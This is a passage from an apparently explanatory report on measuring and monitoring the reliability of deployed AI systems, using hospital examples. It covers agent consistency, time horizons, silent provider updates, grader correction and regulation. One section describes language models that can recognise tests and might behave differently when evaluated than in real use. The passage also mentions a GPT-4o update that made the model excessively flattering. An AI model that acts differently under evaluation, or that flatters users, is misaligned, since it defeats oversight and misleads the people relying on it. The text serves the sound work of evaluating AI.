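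An assessor can handle the open-ended inputs by limiting the claim to one use. For example, the hospital could test whether a named version of the model, given the hospital's notes and fixed instructions, leaves out a recorded allergy in at most 1 in 1,000 summaries. Supporting that claim would take about 3,000 independent summaries with no such omission, by the rule of three. The result would not be evidence of how reliably the same model answers patients' questions.

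### Consistency across repeated tries

Suppose the agent makes a booking correctly on 97% of tries. If the tries are independent, the chance of eight correct bookings in a row is 0.97⁸, or 78%. A clinic that makes eight bookings a day would then have at least one error on more than one day in five.

Repeated tries at the same request are often not independent. One agent might have a 97% chance of success on every request. Another might always succeed on 97 requests out of 100 and always fail on the other three. Both average 97%, and both have a 78% chance of succeeding on all of eight different requests chosen at random. But if one randomly chosen request is run eight times, the chance that every run succeeds is 78% with the first agent and 97% with the second. Staff could catch many of the first agent's errors by running each request twice and comparing the results. That would not work with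 the second agent, whose errors would be the same both times.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistently models answer when a question is repeated or its wording or layout changes slightly. They wrote 136 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and made four versions of each. They then ran 18 models six times on each of the 544 questions. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their chance of answering all four versions of a task correctly four times each averaged 86%.

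If all 16 tries had been independent, that chance would have been about 60%, so the failures were concentrated in certain questions. They were less concentrated in certain tasks. When one of the 12 best models failed on a task, it usually failed on only one version and answered the other three correctly on every run. A test with a single wording may therefore miss a failure on a nearly identical request.

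Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one task about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version produced 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three versions together produced 11. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had the same problem. If the hospital has a second language model check the first, the second will probably catch fewer errors than it would if the two failed independently.

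These rates do not apply to ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The test also does not show that people are more consistent than models, because nobody tested the human raters repeatedly. Working without tools, the raters answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single try, below the best models' scores.

The results also depended on reasoning effort, a setting users can raise to let a model generate more intermediate text before it answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had an 80.5% chance of getting all 16 answers right at high effort and a 63.1% chance at low effort. Counting refusals to answer harmless questions as failures lowered the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by about four percentage points. A reliability claim about a language model should therefore specify the effort setting and whether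 refusals count as failures.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on tasks that require action. They used 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web and in files, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. Their twelve measures fall into four groups:

| Group | What they did | Main results |
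|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared outcomes, actions and costs | Outcomes varied for all models; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random | Most models coped with faulty tools and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Asked for a confidence rating after each task | Calibration improved in newer models; on the general tasks, confidence did not become better at separating successes from failures |
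| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

For a task with success rate p, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds on four runs out of five scores 0.36. Agents that always succeed and agents that always fail both score 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. Using only five runs also overstates an erratic agent's consistency on average. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but over five runs it averages 0.2 by chance.

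Accuracy rose a good deal over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the general ones. Outcomes varied even though the researchers turned off random word choice wherever a model allowed it. Some of the variation comes from rounding in the calculations, which can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

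The customer-service tasks also show how bad labels distort these measures. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks. The agents were more accurate and better calibrated on the remaining 26, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

The study covers two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each, and newer models may do better. In Kelly and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and answered 97.5% of questions correctly four times in a row, so its answers to the same question hardly varied. However, that test used single questions rather than long tasks with tools.

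Rabanser and colleagues rightly leave safety out of their overall score, because an average would hide rare but severe failures. However, the score still averages measures on different scales. A hospital can use it to compare agents, but not to work out how many bookings per thousand an agent would get wrong.

### Longer tasks

An agent that can do an hour's work may still fail at a day's work. The research organization METR measures this with time horizons. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks on which the agent succeeds half the time.

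Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, and h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is (1/2)^(t/h). Doubling the length squares the chance of success. The longest task on which it succeeds with probability p is

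t = h × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

For a system that succeeds half the time on 10-hour tasks, the model gives an 80% success rate on 3.2-hour tasks and 99% on tasks of about 9 minutes. If the model is right, an agent with a long time horizon may be reliable only on very short tasks.

Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's data for six agents about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the same two kinds of curve on mathematical programming problems and found that both ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. But neither comparison tests the prediction for 99% success, because curves that agree near 50% can differ greatly at very high or low success rates.

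A constant failure rate fits the 80% horizons less well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, where a constant failure rate predicts 19 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where a constant failure rate predicts 44 minutes at 80%. Both of METR's 80% figures come from its fitted curve, not from direct counts.

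Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of success as exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k around 0.6 for AI agents. At k = 0.6, the 10-hour system reaches 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute, compared with 9 minutes if the failure rate is constant. The type of curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

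*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success rate against task length cannot show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate is constant on each task. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant on every task, but its 50% horizon is 100 hours for half of the tasks and 1 hour for the rest. It succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of twenty-hour tasks. Success hardly falls between ten and twenty hours because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at ten hours.

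METR's data contain such a mixture. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, all its runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if outcomes depended only on the model, the length of the task and chance. A hospital may therefore be able to find the kinds of task on which its agent nearly always succeeds, but it would need many runs. METR usually runs each task six times, and six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

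Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. Two openly available models were given chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The first model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. The second model got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the request. The puzzles were artificial, but the results are direct evidence against calculating the reliability of a long task from the reliability of its parts.

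In a further experiment, Zhao presented the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value. The first model's error rate on that half returned to the level for short chains. The hospital could similarly split the agent's work into short jobs and have someone check each result before the next job starts, so that an early mistake doesn't carry over.

Time horizons are also imprecise. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems, so length is a poor guide to difficulty in that range, which includes the predicted 9 minutes. ErnestScribbler calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take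 many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could change the result. It also warns that its task set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

The hospital should therefore not infer a success rate of at least 99% from a published horizon. It can instead test the agent on its own booking tasks, where 299 independent successes with no failures would support that claim at 95% confidence.

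### When the provider changes the model

A test result applies to the version tested, and a provider can replace that version without telling its users. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Software that ran these answers directly would have stopped working, even though the model had not become worse at programming.

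The first draft of the paper shows how easily a fixed test can mislead. It used only prime numbers and reported that accuracy fell from 98% to 2%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The behaviour had changed a great deal, but neither version was good at the task.

Providers' own tests can miss harmful changes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable, and began withdrawing the update within days. The company said in May that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery.

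Answers can also get worse when the weights stay the same. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude models. One fault sent some requests to misconfigured servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while most had none. Checking the version number would not have revealed this fault, and averaging over all users would have understated its effect on those who had repeated problems.

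A provider can also serve a different model under an old model's name. During Kelly and colleagues' work in 2026, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers left the older model out of their results. Openly available models avoid forced retirement, but companies may run the same weights differently. Before testing such a model, METR has to look for a provider that runs it stably and correctly.

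The hospital can watch for changes by sending the same set of requests every day. Because answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, it has to compare distributions of answers. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin do this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) with maximum mean discrepancy, the test described earlier for scans, applied to samples of text. With about ten answers per request, they could detect many kinds of alteration. They also tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers detectably different from those produced with the published weights. If a model's weights are secret, the hospital can compare later answers with a large sample saved when it approved the model.

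A changed distribution may be harmless, so the hospital also needs requests with answers it can score. Suppose it has 400 of these, and the model now gets 16 wrong that it used to get right and 4 right that it used to get wrong. If its accuracy had not changed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. If the hospital runs this comparison every day, it should use one of the methods that allow repeated testing. The hospital should also keep the requests private, because a provider could otherwise train on them.

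### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Doctors do not have time to check every discharge summary, so the hospital might have another language model grade the summaries. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend giving the grader explicit written criteria, checking it against human experts, and preferably choosing it from a different model family. Even a good grader makes mistakes, so the raw failure rate calculated from its grades can be far from the true rate.

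The correction uses two numbers from a sample that doctors have also graded. The grader's sensitivity is the share of bad summaries it flags, and its specificity is the share of good ones it passes. If the true failure rate is r, then

observed rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for r gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

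r = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the grader flags 6% of summaries and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the true rate of bad summaries is 0.03/0.77, or about 3.9%. Out of 1,000 summaries, the grader flags about 31 of the 39 bad ones and 29 of the good ones, so nearly half of its flags are false.

The corrected failure rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If doctors estimated the specificity from 300 good summaries, its 95% interval runs from about 0.95 to 0.99, and the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 6.3%. Having doctors check more good summaries would narrow that range, but automatically grading another 10,000 summaries would not. If the formula gives a negative rate, the grader flagged fewer summaries than expected from false alarms alone, either by chance or because the specificity estimate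 is wrong.

The correction is almost useless for rare failures. If 1 summary in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, the same grader flags about 3% of all summaries, and only about 1 in 375 of those flagged contains such an error. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the grader's specificity would be ten times the failure rate the hospital wants to measure. The grader can still reduce the work by selecting summaries for doctors to read, but it would miss a fifth of the dangerous ones.

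Checking only the flagged answers provides half of the inputs to the formula. Kelly and colleagues graded 58,752 answers with a language model, then had a second model review the answers marked wrong, which judged that about 3% of them might be right. This audit puts a limit on how many correct answers were marked wrong, but it did not cover the roughly 53,000 answers marked correct, some of which may have been wrong.

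The formula also assumes that the grader performs as well on new summaries as on the ones doctors checked. A new version of the drafting model may make subtler mistakes, and the grader's provider may change the grader. The hospital should measure sensitivity and specificity again after any change to either model. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether a rise in flags comes from worse summaries or a stricter grader.

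### Incident counts

Companies and journalists publish accounts of AI failures, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from these accounts, or from the reports in the AI Incident Database, unless they also record how much the systems were used. Suppose a company has published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Chance alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 30 for that count. This uncertainty is small compared with not knowing whether the agents performed 100,000 tasks or a billion.

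The count also depends on what the company noticed, what it considered an incident and what it chose to publish. A company that improves its monitoring will find more cases even if its agents behave no worse. A competitor that has published no incidents may have safer agents, or it may not have looked for incidents.

Incident reports are still useful because a single well-documented case disproves a claim that a certain failure cannot happen and gives other users something specific to test for. To get a rate, the hospital should log its own agent's tasks and, as with Waymo's cars and stopped school buses, count the times the failure could happen. If it is worried that the agent will cancel another patient's appointment, it should count the tasks in which the agent had access to other patients' appointments.

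### Tests that a model can recognise

Test results are evidence of a system's reliability only if it behaves in tests as it would in use. Language models may not, because tests often look different from ordinary requests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test conversations from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The ability to recognise a test makes it possible for a model to behave differently in one, but does not show that it does. Such a difference could arise without any intention to deceive, because training may have produced one pattern of answers for exam-like text and another for everyday requests.

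A clean test is weaker evidence of safety if a model might fail in use but not in tests it can recognise. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is safe, a 10% chance that it fails often in both tests and use, and a 10% chance that it fails often in use but never in recognisable tests. A long series of clean tests rules out the model that fails in both. The chance that the model fails only in use rises from 10% to 11%, and more tests of the same kind will not lower it.

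The hospital can make its tests more realistic by building them from its own past requests, but the best evidence comes from actual use. Doctors can grade a random sample of real summaries by the same criteria as the test summaries, matched for the type of patient and request. If 2% fail in the test and 5% fail in use, the test understated the failure rate. The model may have recognized the test, or the real cases may have differed from the test cases in ways the matching missed. Either way, the hospital should rely on the 5% figure.

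## What to do after an alarm or an update

An alarm shows that errors have probably become more common, but not why or what the hospital should do next. Many organizations have no plan for this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), quotes a workshop participant who said it was unclear what anyone was supposed to do after detecting an anomaly.

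### Responding to an alarm

If the alarm concerns dangerous misses, radiologists should immediately start reading every scan without relying on the system. For an ordinary rise in errors, the hospital can investigate first.

The quickest thing to check is the data pipeline, meaning everything between the scanner and the displayed result. The hospital can resubmit a few hundred stored scans whose original outputs it recorded. If the outputs differ, someone has changed the model or the software that prepares the images. If they match, the cause may be a scanner, the patients or the labels. Stored scans bypass the connection from the scanner, so staff should also count incoming scans and missing inputs. A second radiologist should re-read some of the recorded errors, because a new colleague with a stricter standard can raise the measured error rate.

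Next, the hospital should find out which cases are affected. Suppose the last 400 checked scans contain 32 errors, or 8%. If 17 of the errors are among the 100 scans from a new portable machine, the error rate on that machine's scans is 17%, while the rate on the other 300 is still the normal 5%. Anyone who compares enough groups will find one with a high error rate by chance, so the hospital should confirm the pattern on fresh scans. It also has to consider the patients already scanned. If the machine has taken 250 scans a week for eight weeks, radiologists may have to re-read most of those 2,000 scans.

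The hospital can then stop using the system on that machine and keep using it elsewhere. Reading 250 scans a week without the system takes a radiologist about 21 hours at five minutes a scan, so a hospital that cut staff after buying it may have too few radiologists to do this. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, advises buyers to have a way to spot failures and to decide who may switch a device off.

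There are four longer-term responses:

| Response | When it fits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the probabilities or the cutoff | The system still ranks patients well | If a new scanner has damaged the ranking, the adjustment hides the damage |
| Retrain on recent cases | A freshly fitted model does much better on recent scans | The system may have influenced the new outcome labels, and a better average can hide a worse result for some patients |
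| Restore an earlier version | The decline began with an update | It does not help if the scanners or patients have changed |
| Withdraw the system | Nobody can find the cause, or patients would do better without it | Doctors may miss findings that the system would have caught |

Recalibration needs the fewest new labels, and it largely solved the problem after the mammography upgrade described earlier. But it can still affect safety. If it lowers the probability for a collapsed lung from 12% to 8%, a finding that the system used to catch becomes a miss under the hospital's definition.

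Retraining can lower a model's overall error rate while raising it for a subgroup. Suppose the old model gets 72 of 900 department scans wrong (8%) and 14 of 100 bedside scans (14%), and the retrained model gets 45 and 20 wrong. The overall error rate falls from 8.6% to 6.5%, but the bedside rate rises to 20%. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites research by Shen and colleagues showing that additional training data can lower accuracy for the worst-served group, and sometimes overall. A hundred bedside scans are too few to establish such a rise in errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20%, the hospital would need about 600 bedside scans for each version, or fewer if both versions read the same scans.

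A system that no longer meets its reliability claim may still be better than no system. If radiologists alone miss 2 dangerous findings in 10,000 scans and the system's misses have risen from 1 to 1.5, withdrawing it would cause more misses. The decision to withdraw therefore depends on how well the alternative performs as well as on the original claim.

### Why an update resets the evidence

Every response except withdrawal puts a different system into use, and the existing evidence is about the old one. The X-ray claim needs 30 weeks of use without a dangerous miss, so if the developer updates the model monthly, no version is used long enough to support it. Each version reads only about 4,300 scans, and a month without a dangerous miss supports only an upper limit of about 1 in 1,450 on the miss rate, seven times the claimed rate. Pooling the months, as Waymo pools its software versions,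 supports a claim only about the average version.

Nobody can calculate in advance how retraining will change a network's error rate, and Hatherley warns that even minor updates can change a model's behaviour dramatically. The next update could make a system fail more often even if each version so far has failed less often than the one before. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions directly on such trends, using the example of how often human drivers have to take over from self-driving cars.

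### Counting the old version's record

An assessor can use the old record if there is good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to this case. The assessor states a confidence f that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one is. They call this belief "unconditional improvement". As the old version's clean record grows without limit, the lowest confidence that the new version meets the claim, after n clean scans of its own, approaches

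f(1 − e)ⁿ / [f(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁿ].

This is the earlier conservative formula, but f replaces c, the confidence that the system meets the stricter target e. With c at 0.5, the new version needs about 32,700 clean scans to reach 95% confidence if the old record doesn't count. If the old record is very long, the new version needs about 8,300 when f is 0.9 and none when f is 0.95.

The old record alone cannot raise confidence above f. Collecting even 8,300 scans takes eight weeks, so with monthly updates, f would have to be about 0.93 for confidence to reach 95% by the time the next version arrives. The theorem also covers only records without failures. A system that misses 1 dangerous finding in 100,000 scans has a 41% chance of at least one miss in a year, so few hospitals will have a long record without failures to carry forward.

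The belief in improvement is easiest to justify when the new version adds a safeguard and changes nothing else. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of an independent monitor that can only trigger a safety action. For X-rays, the developer could keep the old model and add a second one that can add findings but not remove them. The pair would catch everything the old model caught but raise more false alarms. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, so the assessor would have to estimate f from how often similar updates have made systems worse.

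If the assessor's belief is slightly weaker, evidence that the old version is safe can count against the new one. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the new version is no worse, without adding "however safe the old one is". This is compatible with a 90% chance that both versions miss 1 in 100,000, and a 10% chance that the old version is perfect and the new one is bad. In that case, a clean record of 300,000 scans from the old version makes it more likely that the old version is perfect, and so raises the chance that the new one is bad from 10% to 69%.

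Safety standards often accept "proven in use" arguments, which rely on a system's record before a change. *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, 2024) points out that the guidelines do not specify how much weight the earlier evidence deserves, which invites undue optimism. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) finds that the earlier evidence helps most while the new version has little record of its own.

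### Staged release

A developer can also release a system to a few users and add more as it runs longer without failures. This is attractive for self-driving cars because, as *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes, only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about their safety, but that uncertainty is too great to justify large-scale use.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast the release can widen. Instead of trying to establish a very low failure rate, they ask how much longer the system can run with an acceptable chance of no accident at all. They call this amount of use the confidence horizon. In the simplest case, the assessor has some prior confidence that the system contains no dangerous faults, and the horizon is a multiple of the clean record so far.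 The table gives the prior confidence needed:

| Horizon, as a multiple of the clean record | For a 90% chance of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A neural network can't be assumed to have no faults, but for short periods a very low failure rate has almost the same effect as having none. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that the X-ray system misses at most 1 dangerous finding in 100,000 scans, and accepts a 10% risk of a miss in each stage. After 500 scans on one ward without a miss, the system can read about 1,500 more. If it misses nothing in those either, the table would allow another 6,000, but treating the failure rate as zero is a poor approximation over that many scans, since even a system that meets the target has a 6% chance of a miss.

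A system whose use grows rapidly reaches the horizon sooner. Suppose the horizon is three times the exposure in the clean record. If the number of hospitals stays constant, one clean year supports another three. If hospitals join at a steady rate, total exposure grows with the square of time, and one clean year supports only one more (√(3 + 1) − 1 = 1).

In the simple version of the method, a single accident removes all confidence. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, so after an update the developer has to start again at the first ward unless the old record can be carried over. Bishop and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to combine the two methods. They also warn that repairs to a learned system may make its failure rate fluctuate rather than steadily fall.

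### Running both versions, and updating less often

The X-ray hospital can run a new version on all 52,000 of last year's scans, perhaps overnight, because a stored scan stays the same whichever version reads it. If the new version misses none of the dangerous findings among them, it will have exceeded the required 29,960 scans without a miss. Car makers can't reuse recorded drives in this way, because a different decision by the car can change what other drivers do next. Developers then have to simulate what would have happened, and Salako and Muhammad caution that the result depends on the simulation model.

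Such a replay is convincing only if the outcome labels are complete, the developer has not trained or tuned the model on those scans, and next month's scans will resemble last year's. The last condition is doubtful after an alarm, because new kinds of scan may be the reason for the update. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A version with a miss rate at the limit has about a 0.6% chance of reading all 52,000 scans without a dangerous miss. If a developer submitted 12 such versions in a year and their misses were unrelated, the chance that at least one passed would be about 6%.

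To account for recent changes, the hospital can run the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks and have radiologists examine the scans on which the two versions disagree. Four weeks would bring about 40 dangerous findings. If both versions caught them all, the hospital could be 95% confident that the new version misses no more than about 7% of such findings. The claimed limit is 1%, so this comparison would detect a badly broken update but not a moderately worse one.

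Updating less often is the simplest solution. With one update a year, the hospital could complete the 30-week demonstration and benefit from it for the remaining 22 weeks. The model would become more outdated between updates, though the effect may be small. Among the Hong Kong models for predicting deaths, one fitted to data five years old did as well as the newest. Urgent repairs can't wait for the annual update, but the developer can keep them separate from optional improvements, so that fewer changes interrupt the record.

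### Updates that users cannot follow

An update can improve a model and still make its users' decisions worse for a time. Doctors learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people and AI systems working together. Accuracy recovers as users adjust, but patients are at risk in the meantime.

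Hatherley calls the underlying problem update opacity, which occurs when experts cannot tell why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. If two patients with the same symptoms get different diagnoses a month apart, the doctor doesn't know whether the system has improved or deteriorated. The same problem can arise on a single day if two hospitals tune their copies separately. Ordinary explanation tools do not help, because they describe only the current version.

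One remedy is to measure compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose the old version read 1,900 of 2,000 scans correctly and the new one reads 1,920 correctly, including 1,860 of those 1,900. The error rate has fallen from 5% to 4% and compatibility is about 98%, but the new version makes 40 new errors on scans of a kind where doctors may have learned to trust the system. A hospital should look at those 40 before release, but requiring perfect compatibility would mean rejecting an update that is better overall.

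Developers could also issue an "update card" listing changes in accuracy, training data and known limitations. Hatherley doubts that the card would help a doctor with a particular patient and thinks it would be impractical if updates come every other day. Explanations of why two versions disagree would be more relevant, but they would only approximate the real reasons and might make doctors overconfident. These objections are mostly philosophical, and a hospital could test them by measuring doctors' accuracy before and after an update.

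### Who has to monitor

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and hospitals have reporting duties too. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the developer describes the intended changes, how it will test each one, and the risks. It can then release updates that stay within the plan without applying again. Even when the plan permits an update, a version released last week has only a week's record of use.

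The FDA's work on measuring how AI devices perform in real use is at an early stage. ECRI (2026) announced on December 3 that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the devices' performance, and Health Data Management reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help develop the framework. In August, ECRI (2026) had expanded its problem-reporting network to investigate AI errors in patient care. That network may reveal faults that hospitals should test for.

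Rules for generative AI are less settled. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use it, including how to monitor them after release. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

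Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this requirement was to start on August 2, 2026 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, so developers should check the Act's current text. EU medical-device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

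Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars. Its order does not require them to report mileage, so an assessor has to get it from another source, such as the figures Waymo publishes.

Rao and colleagues, whose report imposes no duties on anyone, divide monitoring into six categories. The last column applies them to the X-ray system:

| Category | Question | What the hospital could check |
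|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Errors and calibration on checked scans |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Scans that get a late reading or none |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Correct warnings that doctors ignore |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Altered images and unauthorized access |
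| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Updates outside the approved plan |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Patients' health across the region |

The report draws these categories and a long list of problems from three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. The gaps include a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods, poor sharing of information about incidents, and too little research on how people and AI systems influence each other. Organizations monitoring functionality lack established baselines and thresholds for action, and often lack reliable correct answers to score against. Participants also mentioned the cost of monitoring, the shortage of qualified staff and the weak incentives to report incidents. Because the report collects opinions, it does not show how common each problem is. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, lists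 open questions, including how often to monitor and whether to base monitoring on the level of risk.
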